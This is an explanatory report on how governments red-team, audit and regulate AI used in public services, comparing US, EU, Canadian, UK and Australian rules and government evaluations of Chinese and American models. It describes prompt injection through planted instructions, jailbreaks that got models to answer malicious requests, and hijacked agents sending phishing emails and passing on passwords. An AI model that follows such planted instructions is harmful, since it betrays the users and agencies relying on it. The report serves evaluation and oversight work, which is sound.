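# Red-teaming and independent auditing of AI systems used by governments

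## What gets tested, who tests it, and with what access

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to screen benefit claims, pick out suspects from photographs, support clinicians and answer questions from the public. They buy most of it from outside companies. Red-teaming and auditing are two ways to find out whether such a system works and whom it might hurt. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. An audit is an examination of a system or an organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported judgement. People still use both terms loosely. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in early 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that consistent practices for evaluating AI were only starting to emerge.

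### A chatbot and its suppliers

Suppose a welfare agency hires a contractor to build a chatbot that answers questions about housing benefit. The contractor rents a model from a commercial developer, which runs it on its own computers. The chain has four parties: the model developer, the contractor (often called the integrator), the agency and the claimant. The developer and the contractor are both suppliers, meaning outside companies that provide the model or the finished system. The agency is the government body that uses the system and is responsible for its effects, but it probably knows less about the model than either supplier does.

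Problems can start anywhere along the chain. The developer may have trained the model on last year's benefit rates, or another country's. The model may also change after the contractor has tested it. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a provider may serve a degraded version of a model because of compression, software bugs or configuration changes, and that average scores can hide the difference. The network's members, from nine countries and the European Union, test models for governments.

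The contractor writes instructions for the model, connects it to a store of documents on the benefit rules, adds filters and builds the web page. An outdated leaflet in the store can lead the model to give a fluent but wrong answer. A wrong answer can also come from a prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that the model reads, and the model follows them instead of the contractor's.

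The agency decides which questions the chatbot may take, when it hands over to a caseworker and who can switch it off. *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference model for departments from the UK's Central Digital and Data Office, lists typical failures on the agency's side, including weak human control, unclear governance, evidence scattered across the organisation, and no fallback when a supplier becomes unavailable.

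A real claimant may leave out the fact that decides her case, or write in a dialect that no tester tried. If the chatbot wrongly tells her that she does not qualify, she may never apply. Without a claim, refusal or appeal, the agency has no record of the mistake.

The model is the trained component of a larger system, which also includes data, instructions, tools, an interface and human operators. Claimants deal with the whole system. A developer can publish excellent scores for the model while the contractor's document store is a year out of date. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call it an abstraction error to judge a whole system from one component tested in isolation. They add that an audit of a company that builds on somebody else's model is fully credible only if an auditor has also examined that model.

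Methods for examining the assembled system are still at an early stage. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a scoping review of audits of AI system integration, counted more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals.

### Five kinds of examination

A benchmark evaluation gives a model or system a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. For the chatbot, caseworkers might write 500 questions and agree on the right answers. CDDO sets default thresholds by risk tier, and puts advice to citizens "with real consequence" in R3, the second-highest of its four tiers. An R3 service must get at least 92% of answers right, so the chatbot could get up to 40 of the 500 wrong. It must also make unsupported claims on no more than 2% of representative prompts and keep the accuracy gap between protected groups within five percentage points.

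NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes performance on one fixed test from performance on the wider population of similar questions. The agency wants to know how the system performs on the wider population, but caseworkers' questions represent that population only if claimants ask things the way caseworkers imagine.

Red-teaming tests whether someone can make the system fail, and how. A red team might upload a tenancy agreement with a hidden instruction in it, or pose as a landlord to try to get a tenant's details. One success proves that a weakness exists, but a week of failed attempts doesn't prove that there is none. Neither result measures how often ordinary claimants get bad advice. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) therefore adds field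 testing, where people use the system in realistic scenarios that can reveal unintended effects.

Before launch, an agency uses an impact assessment to judge whom a system might harm, how badly, and whether to go ahead. CDDO wants privacy and equality assessments signed off before any real user tries a service. An official can write an assessment without a working chatbot, so it is a forecast, and its accuracy depends on the official's guesses about who will use the system.

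Monitoring starts once the system is in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, count any measurement in that period as monitoring and sort it by six questions:

- Does the system still work as intended?
- Does its infrastructure give consistent service?
- Is it transparent to the people who use it, and of good quality?
- Is it secure against attack and misuse?
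- Does it comply with rules and directives?
- Does it promote human flourishing on a large scale?

They give two reasons why testing before release cannot settle these. Most of it happens in controlled settings, and a generative model can respond differently to the same input. For the housing chatbot, a third reason is that benefit rates change.

An auditor decides whether a system or organisation meets stated criteria. The evidence may include benchmark scores, red-team findings, monitoring logs, contracts and staff interviews. Without agreed criteria, the auditor has little to judge against, and the integration audits in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* resembled evaluations more than audits. Over half of the documents did not specify who the auditor should be.

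Other sources define these terms differently. CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025) distinguishes testing, which produces evidence, from evaluation, which interprets it, and assurance, which gives confidence that a system is ready. The International Network calls a single set of tasks an "evaluation" but notes that many people call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole exercise. A contract for "an evaluation" could therefore cover either a single set of tasks or the whole exercise.

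### Red-teaming according to CISA

The term "red-teaming" causes the most confusion, because some people use it for a method and others for an arrangement between organisations. In *AI Red Teaming*, Spring and Bawa of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) define it as the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems. They treat red-teaming as one part of AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), and AI TEVV as a branch of the TEVV that software engineers have practised for more than four decades.

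Spring and Bawa argue that safety risk, the need for reliability in unfamiliar conditions, and unpredictability are not unique to AI. In 1986, a software flaw in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine led to several deaths because operations ran in the wrong order, a kind of fault that is hard to reproduce. Designers of automated braking already test for unfamiliar conditions such as slick roads and unexpected pedestrians. Ordinary software can also be unpredictable. A 2021 flaw in the NGINX web server meant that an attacker could take over the whole machine by changing a few bytes of input. Spring and Bawa conclude that AI needs new tools within the existing process, and that a parallel process would waste time and money. CISA already includes AI systems in its security assessments and has begun to receive requests for penetration tests of language models.

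This is persuasive as advice on organisation, since an agency that already pays penetration testers can have them test the chatbot too. It is less helpful for deciding what to test. Engineers verify software against a specification, and nobody has a specification for everything a claimant might type. Someone at the agency has to write down what counts as a correct answer about housing benefit before any tester can mark one wrong.

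CISA's definition also excludes a lot of what other organisations call red-teaming. On its wording, a department that has its own team attack its chatbot for a month has not red-teamed it. Two UK government documents from the same year differ on who should do the work. CDDO makes a safety lead accountable for the red team and gives the work to security staff and red-teamers, all roles within the department's own governance structure. Four months later, the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) suggested red-teaming by "external experts independent from the AI project team". It is safer to use "red-teaming" to mean the method, and to ask separately who did the work.

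### Inside, hired or independent

In first-party testing, the developer or user does the testing. Examples are the model developer's tests before release and the agency's own trials of the chatbot. In second-party testing, the developer or user hires an outside tester, as when the contractor hires a security firm. In third-party testing, a body independent of both does the testing, such as a state audit office, which examines government on behalf of parliament or the public.

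Most testing has been first-party. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) found that developers mostly evaluated their unreleased and proprietary systems in-house and chose which results to disclose. The UK's cross-government testing framework, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, lists external assessors or auditors only "where applicable".

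"Independent" is harder to define. A reviewer inside the welfare agency who had no part in building the chatbot satisfies the UK toolkit's suggestion that separate teams carry out tests to counter groupthink and the sunk cost fallacy. She does not satisfy its wording on red-teaming, because she is not external. Her work is first-party testing. She can read complaints and chat logs that an outsider might never see, but she reports to the people who want the chatbot launched.

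If the contractor pays an outside firm to examine the same chatbot, that is second-party testing by the definitions above, though the firm may well advertise it as third-party. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) observe in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that the audited party pays for most so-called third-party audits of algorithms. Brundage and colleagues report that AI developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that draw on non-public information.

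Ghanem and Al-Bander replace the yes-or-no label of independence with a scale. Self-review scores 0, review by a second team in the same reporting line scores 1, and review by a separate organisation that the audited party pays scores 2. An auditor whom somebody else appoints and pays, and who has enforceable rights of access, scores 3. The reviewer gets a 1 and the firm a 2. That ranking assumes a single audited party, but the chatbot has several. The reviewer is judging her own employer when she assesses whether the agency was right to launch without enough caseworkers to take over difficult chats. But she is independent of the contractor when she assesses whether its document store is accurate, and with a contractual right to inspect the store she comes close to a 3. On that question, the firm is judging its own client. A description of a test as "independent" therefore needs to specify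 which party the tester is independent of.

Independence depends on technology as well as on money and reporting lines. An examiner who marks the chatbot's answers with the same model that wrote them will tend to miss the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how many of the faults caused by a prompt injection and missed by the audited system an auditor would catch and report. The result is 8.9% for an outside firm using the same model family and 51.6% for an internal team with different technology and tamper-proof records. They assumed the inputs rather than measuring them, so the figures illustrate how much shared technology could matter but are not evidence of how real auditors perform.

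### Levels of access

Testers' access to a system also limits what they can find. The table lists the levels of access that Casper and colleagues distinguish, and its last column applies them to the chatbot.

| Access | What the tester gets | Tests it makes possible | Who can grant it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and reads outputs | Test sets, manual attacks, automated trial and error | The agency |
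| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each word | Attacks that those probabilities guide | The model developer |
| White-box | Weights and internal activity, and the ability to train the model further | Stronger automated attacks, study of the model's mechanisms, searches for dormant abilities | The model developer |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, deployment details, internal test results | Checks on data and method, better-aimed tests | The contractor for its instructions and document store, the developer for training data |

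"De facto white-box" access is a halfway arrangement in which testers can run any analysis they like on the model but cannot copy it. "White-box" is sometimes used more loosely to mean inspecting code, weights and training data together.

Black-box testing is the easiest to arrange. In the ARIA pilot, NIST (2025) tested applications through a programming interface, without examining their internal workings. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, while Casper and colleagues consider it insufficient for a rigorous audit.

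For the welfare agency, the practical drawback of black-box access is that a tester cannot study components separately. If the chatbot quotes the wrong savings limit, the error may come from the model or from an old leaflet in the document store, and the two can look identical from outside. The agency then knows it has a fault but not which supplier has to fix it. It can give a tester only the access that its contracts secure, so a clause left out at purchase can limit every later examination.

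### Finding faults and acting on them

Whether the tests find real faults is a separate question from whether agencies run them and act on the results, and each needs its own evidence. A contractor can commission an excellent red-team exercise and never read the report, and an agency can complete every test on its list using questions so easy that any chatbot would pass. Records of compliance, for instance with the seven minimum practices that US federal policy requires for high-impact AI (AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effect on rights or safety), show that somebody did the work but not that it caught any faults.

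Whether a test happens can depend on how a service is classified. Under CDDO's model, an R3 service gets comprehensive red-teaming, while external audit begins at R4, the tier for legal or safety consequences and vulnerable groups. Advice to citizens is R3, but some people who ask about housing benefit are about to lose their homes, so a cautious official could reasonably choose R4. The service owner is accountable for that choice and would also have to undergo the audit.

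Once a fault is found, someone able to repair it has to hear about it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and drew on consultations with 49 experts. It uses "flaw" for conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of policy or another undesirable effect, and "incident" for an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach. Researchers who found flaws often did not know what to report or where, and organisations that received reports rarely passed them on to others affected. The study concerns general-purpose AI rather than public services, but a welfare adviser who catches the chatbot in a mistake would also have to work out whether to tell the agency, the contractor or the developer. If the mistake came from a leaflet in the contractor's document store, reporting it to the developer would not correct the leaflet.

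Even a repaired fault can come back. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may mislead within days or weeks, as models, surrounding software and users' behaviour change. By default, CDDO expects a service to pause whenever the provider changes the model, until the department has tested it again. This works only if the developer announces the change or the department notices it.

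## What the written rules require

The main rulebook for US federal agencies' own use of AI is a document called *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, usually known by its number, M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, sent it to all departments on 3 April 2025. The memo is largely about using more AI, sooner. Most of its safeguards are in one section and are mandatory only for high-impact AI.

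### Which uses count as high-impact

OMB treats AI as high-impact if an agency relies on the output as "a principal basis" for what it decides or does, and the result has legal or other significant consequences for any of the following: civil rights and privacy; access to education, housing, credit, jobs and similar programmes; access to critical government services; health and safety; critical infrastructure or public safety; and strategic assets such as classified information. OMB also lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing foreign nationals who want to enter the country, detecting benefit fraud and deciding who remains eligible for benefits.

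OMB does not define "principal basis". Human oversight doesn't exempt a use from the high-impact category, but under a footnote, AI can be part of a high-impact process without its output being a principal basis for the result. The same phrase introduces the 15 categories, so AI in them is presumed high-impact only if it already serves as a principal basis for a decision. The list establishes that a decision about benefits is serious enough, but not whether a fraud score that a caseworker glances at contributes enough to that decision.

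OMB's list includes pre-employment screening, but in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants for federal jobs probably falls outside the stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Both positions can be correct if recruiters treat the AI's output as one consideration among several. To find out whether they do, an agency would have to measure how often recruiters depart from what the AI suggests.

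The housing chatbot would also be hard to classify if a US federal agency ran it. One of the presumed categories covers people's ability to apply for critical benefits, including public housing. But if a claimant gives up after a wrong answer, she has made that decision, not the agency. OMB does recognise, in a separate list of ways risks arise, that it may not be apparent that any decision took place, so an official could classify the chatbot either way.

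"An appropriate agency official" must notify the chief AI officer in writing to take a use in a presumed category out of the high-impact group. The chief AI officer can overrule that determination at any time. The memorandum is unclear about when agencies must report determinations to OMB. Its body requires reports on request, while the table of deadlines at the end requires them every year. The agency must also publish a summary of each determination and the reason for it, as far as law and government policy allow.

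### The seven minimum practices

For each high-impact use, an agency has to do the following:

- test the system before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks;
- complete an impact assessment, covering the system's purpose, data, likely effects and costs;
- monitor the system in use, with periodic human review "where feasible";
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe;
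- offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate, and take it into account.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document all this. If a use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" the AI function. Agencies themselves report whether they comply.

OMB requires an agency to stop using AI whose risks it can't properly mitigate, but it sets no pass mark and lets the agency judge what level of performance is appropriate. The UK's CDDO, by contrast, has a default pass mark of 92% for a service like the housing chatbot. A US agency could find that its chatbot gets 80% of answers right and still meet the testing requirement by writing a plan to reduce the harm and having an official sign it.

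The testing duty is also weaker for bought systems, which are the usual kind. An agency without access to the code, model or data must use other methods, and OMB gives two examples. The agency can query the service and observe the outputs (black-box testing), or it can give its evaluation data to the supplier and get the results back. With the second method, the supplier tests its own product. The welfare agency would send its 500 questions to the contractor and receive a score, and the rules don't require the agency to watch the run or repeat any of it.

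A supplier that has seen the test questions can tune its system to them. OMB's procurement advice addresses this risk by encouraging agencies to ensure that suppliers don't train on the test data, and to test the systems they buy in real-world conditions. But this is a recommendation, and it applies "where practicable".

Someone "within the agency who has not been involved in the development" must independently review the impact assessment and note any concerns or gaps. The comments go into the file and to the official who accepts the risk, who then signs. The reviewer doesn't have to examine the system itself and has no power to stop it. If the reviewer shares a reporting line with the developers, the arrangement scores 1 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale.

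### Pilots, waivers and national security

Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are "of limited scale and duration" and the chief AI officer certifies them. OMB sets no maximum number of users or months. The agency must still apply the practices where practicable and let people opt in or out when possible. It must keep a central record of its certifications, but it has to publish summaries only of determinations and waivers. A pilot is a sensible way to learn how a system behaves with real claimants, but those claimants can lose benefits and have less protection than people who come later.

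Chief AI officers can also waive one or more of the practices for a specific use if following them would leave people's safety or rights at greater risk overall, or if it would be "an unacceptable impediment" to the agency's critical work. The second ground is broader, since a busy agency could claim that almost any delay meets it. The chief AI officer cannot delegate the decision, and must put the reasons in writing, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. OMB doesn't cap the number of renewals. The public gets a summary of the waiver, subject to the same legal limits as for determinations.

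Intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices, though OMB encourages them to comply. The memorandum also does not cover AI that is a component of a national security system, whichever agency runs it. Other policies govern those systems, and the White House has been revising them too. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a directive that calls for deeper partnerships with AI companies. The Defense Department is not exempt as a whole from the minimum practices, but it does not have to list its individual AI uses in a public inventory.

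No one outside the executive branch enforces these requirements. OMB can ask for documents and hold reviews, but the memorandum sets no fines and, according to a footnote, "does not create rights or obligations for the public". A claimant who loses her benefits because an agency skipped the required testing would have to rely on another law.

### Red-teaming and outside audits in US policy

OMB's M-25-21 does not require red-teaming or an outside audit. It names the deliberate manipulation of AI as a source of risk and requires agencies to monitor security, but they can do that without attacking their own systems. An agency's AI governance board may consult outside experts "as needed", but this is advice on policy and much less than an audit.

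The previous memorandum didn't require them either. The Biden administration issued M-24-10, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in 2024, and M-25-21 has since replaced it. In its advice on buying generative AI, M-24-10 encouraged agencies to write contracts that require "results of internal or external testing", including red-teaming. A supplier could have met that requirement with a report by its own staff. The independent evaluation in M-24-10 was also internal, although the evaluator had to review test results along with the impact assessment and check that the system worked as intended.

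The two memoranda have a lot in common, including identical wording for the waiver grounds. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace both to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics, which led first to the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that the newer one drops some presumed categories, including election infrastructure and copying a person's likeness without consent.

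The changes in the duties themselves probably matter more. For AI that affected people's rights, M-24-10 required agencies to test whether the system performed worse for some demographic groups, to tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, and to offer a human alternative where practicable. M-25-21 has no separate duty to do any of these. Agencies now have to consider unlawful discrimination in the impact assessment and watch for civil rights violations during monitoring. M-24-10 also required human review at least once a year, with new testing in real conditions, while M-25-21 only requires periodic review. M-24-10 had no general exemption for pilots, and only the chief AI officer could decide that a use presumed to be covered was not.

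In July 2024 MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs federally funded research centres, proposed a much stricter rule to the next president. Its paper *AI Red Teaming: Advancing Safe and Secure AI Systems* recommended requiring independent parties to red-team high-risk AI before the executive branch buys it, and again while agencies adopt and operate it. MITRE also wanted the government to publish the reports where appropriate, and expected the president to direct agencies to start within six months of taking office.

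The timing is the best part of the proposal. Before a purchase, an agency can still decline to buy, and a supplier that wants the contract has a reason to grant access. MITRE claimed only that a red-teamed system is "safer" in the areas the team investigated, and said people will probably discover new weaknesses in both existing and new systems. It also said that red-teaming must be properly resourced to be effective, but declined to discuss funding. Without a cost estimate, it is hard to tell whether small agencies could have complied, or whether they would have bought cheap, superficial exercises to satisfy the rule.

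OMB issued M-25-21 nine months later without such a mandate. It told agencies to keep risk management proportionate to the expected risk and to avoid "redundancy and unnecessary burden". That is a fair argument against red-teaming every translation tool, but a weaker one against red-teaming systems that identify suspects or stop benefits, which OMB puts in its highest category.

### The EU AI Act

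The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places most duties on the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system, has fewer duties. A welfare agency that buys a system is a deployer, and one that builds its own is also a provider. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including deciding who is eligible for public benefits, some police and border work, and identifying people by their faces. A chatbot that only explains the benefit rules probably isn't on the list.

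Before a high-risk system goes on the market, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy, human oversight and security. The provider does this alone for nearly everything in Annex III. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirm that only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. A company that sells a tool for scoring benefit claims therefore certifies its own product.

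Even for biometrics, a provider that has fully applied the official European standards may assess itself. Otherwise it must use a notified body, a private or public assessor designated by a national authority. If the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, the regulator replaces the notified body. This is the most independent assessment that these rules require, because the regulator works for neither the customer nor the provider.

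The requirement for an outside assessor may not last. Once the standards are finished, a maker of facial recognition for the police can follow them and skip the assessor. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

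Public authorities must themselves carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using most kinds of Annex III system. The assessment describes how and how often the authority will use the system, who could be affected, what harm they might suffer and what the authority will do if that happens. The authority sends the result to the regulator but doesn't need approval. The 2026 amendments let authorities reuse parts of their data protection assessments and require the EU's AI Office to produce a questionnaire for the rights assessment. This avoids duplicated work, but it also makes it easier to fill in the form without thinking about the people affected.

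Authorities must register their use in an EU database, including a summary of the rights assessment. For law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, the entry omits the summary and goes into a section that only the European Commission and certain regulators can see. So the public will know least about uses where a mistake can lead to arrest or deportation.

None of the requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. The Annex III rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the amendments entered into force six days earlier and moved the date to 2 December 2027, on the grounds that standards and national authorities weren't ready. If a system intended for public authorities is already on the market by then, its providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. This extension applies to the type and model, so an authority could buy a new copy in 2029 of a product first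 sold in 2027, and it would not have to comply until August 2030 unless its design had changed significantly.

Some parts of the Act do apply. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing persons and preventing terrorist attacks. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also carry out adversarial testing, which is effectively red-teaming. But that duty concerns large-scale risks from the model, so the tests need not include questions about subjects such as housing benefit.

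Breaches can lead to orders from regulators and to fines. Each member state decides how far it will fine its own public bodies.

### Canada, the UK and Australia

Canada goes further than the US on outside review. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, a federal department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four impact levels, and publish the result. For systems at level II or above, the department must also get a peer review from at least one qualified expert, or two at level IV. The expert may come from a university, a non-governmental organisation, another part of government or a contractor. Since 2023, departments have had to publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes live.

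So an outsider can learn what the reviewer thought, a right that M-25-21 does not give people in the US. However, the department chooses the reviewer and may pay for the work, which makes some of these reviews second-party. The directive also leaves open whether the reviewer tests the system or only reads the documentation. If a department breaks the rules, the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that issued them, can take measures under the law on public finances.

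Of these governments, only the UK has texts that list both red-teaming and external audit as steps for a department's riskier services. Both steps come from CDDO's reference model, but a department that ignores the model doesn't break any AI statute. Central departments do have to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly, with exemptions for matters such as security.

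Australia relies on accountable officials. The second version of its Policy for the Responsible Use of AI in Government, in effect since December 2025, requires agencies to name people responsible for their AI uses, keep an internal register, and assess for themselves the impact of uses that meet certain criteria. Each agency's public transparency statement describes its general approach and may not show how any one system performed.

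| Rule | Who must test | Independent of whom | What is published | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: M-25-21 | The agency, which may rely on the supplier's results | An internal reviewer, independent of the development team | Inventory of uses; summaries of determinations and waivers | The agency must stop the use; no fines |
| EU: most Annex III uses (from December 2027) | The provider | Nobody | Database entry, hidden for police, migration and border uses | Orders and fines; each state decides about public bodies |
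| EU: biometrics (from December 2027) | The provider, plus a notified body or regulator unless it follows the standards | The outside assessor, if there is one, is independent of the provider | As above | As above |
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | The department, with a peer review from level II | Varies: the department picks the reviewer and may pay | Impact assessment; peer review or summary | Measures by the Treasury Board |
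| UK: CDDO's reference model | The department, with an external audit in the top tier | The external auditor is independent of the department | Records of algorithmic tools, under a separate standard | No AI-specific penalty |
| Australia: AI policy | The agency, through its own impact assessment | Nobody outside the agency | General transparency statement | No set penalty |

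## Laboratory tests of models by government evaluators

An agency that rents a model often has only the supplier's claims about how well it works. Some governments therefore employ their own testers, who examine models before or soon after release, but not for any particular public service. These testers include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both are independent of the developers, so their work counts as third-party testing.

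On 29 September 2026 the White House told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump's super intelligence rebrand* (The News International, 2026), and CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its published evaluations carry the old name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the risks the centre focuses on. None of the evaluations below includes a question about housing benefit.

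### Setting up a test

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of the procedure. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, so anyone can download and run it on their own computers.

CAISI first chose nine benchmarks for ability in hacking, software, science and mathematics, and separate tests for security and refusals. A program can check the results of most of the tasks. In ExploitBench, the model gets a vulnerable version of the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. In PortBench, the model rewrites a software tool in another programming language, and its score is the share of hidden test cases that the new version passes. CAISI used other models to grade some open-ended answers.

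A developer may have trained its model, deliberately or not, on any test available online, so CAISI built PortBench itself and keeps it private. The table compares GLM-5.2 with two American models, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The scores are percentages, with standard errors.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (public, software) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
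| PortBench (private, software) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (public, science) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |
| ExploitBench (public, hacking) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |

Z.ai's model, GLM-5.2, trails GPT-5.5 by 6 percentage points on the public software test and by 36 on the private one, PortBench. GLM-5.2 may have been trained on the public problems, but the comparison with Opus 4.8 supports that less well. Odds are a fairer measure here, because gaps in percentage points shrink near the top of a scale, and the odds of success for Opus 4.8 are about 2.2 times those for GLM-5.2 on both tests. PortBench may instead suit GPT-5.5. Either way, the private test was useful, because Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, and CAISI found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

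The way a tester runs a model also affects its score. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings, using the compressed version that Z.ai seems to serve to users. To rule out set-up errors, it reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks. For mathematics, it used Z.ai's prompt for formatting answers, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. It tested the American models' hacking skills with their outer safeguards switched off, because a refusal would otherwise look like a lack of ability. It tested safeguards on the public versions.

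Standard errors show which gaps could be due to chance. The half-point difference between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 in science could be, but their 19-point difference on PortBench probably isn't, because it is about three times its standard error. CAISI also combines the results into a single scale using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task, so if one model has a 50% chance, a model 400 points ahead has about a 91% chance. None of these figures shows whether the tasks suit the user's purpose.

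### DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the largest gaps in ability were in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. The security results are more relevant to a government agency. CAISI built agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) and exposed them to malicious instructions. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and passed on users' passwords. When testers used a common jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's refusals), the same DeepSeek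 model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI is independent of DeepSeek but not of the US government, which wants American AI to win. In the announcement, the commerce secretary said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Readers can repeat the public benchmarks but have to trust CAISI on the private ones. Still, CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese developers. In spring 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, though it put the model eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In 2025 it had reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at the time for similar performance. Findings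 about cost depend heavily on which American model CAISI picks.

The GLM-5.2 assessment was mixed. One test placed the model in a simulated office with emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contained hidden instructions. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none hijacked the model. A program that searches for attacks tailored to each model was more successful, though GLM-5.2 seemed to resist it for longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. Z.ai had published no results on hijacking, hacking or safeguards, so CAISI's results in these areas were new information rather than a check on the developer's.

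GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 questions with an openly malicious purpose, such as how to evade common cyber defences. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building working attacks step by step. A tester who had only asked the questions would have greatly overestimated the safeguards. Because the model is open-weight, a user who runs it privately can also remove its refusals altogether.

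In July 2026 UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested only the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests. On one of them, the 41-task ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks. A week earlier, CAISI's own assessment had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the same benchmark, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The difference between the two GLM-5.2 scores is larger than that error would suggest, so the set-ups probably differed.

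The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, but with so few attempts, its true success rate could be from under 1% to about 45%. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. They also note that their network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built route to the end.

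Results like these go out of date quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, less than a month after CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2, and NIST has since added an item on the new model to its list of work.

### NIST's platform for hidden tests

On 27 July 2026 NIST announced a more general way of keeping test data secret, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (Bennet, 2026) describes a voluntary service for organisations that have test data and developers that want to compare their models. NIST keeps the data in a closed environment, so developers can't train on it.

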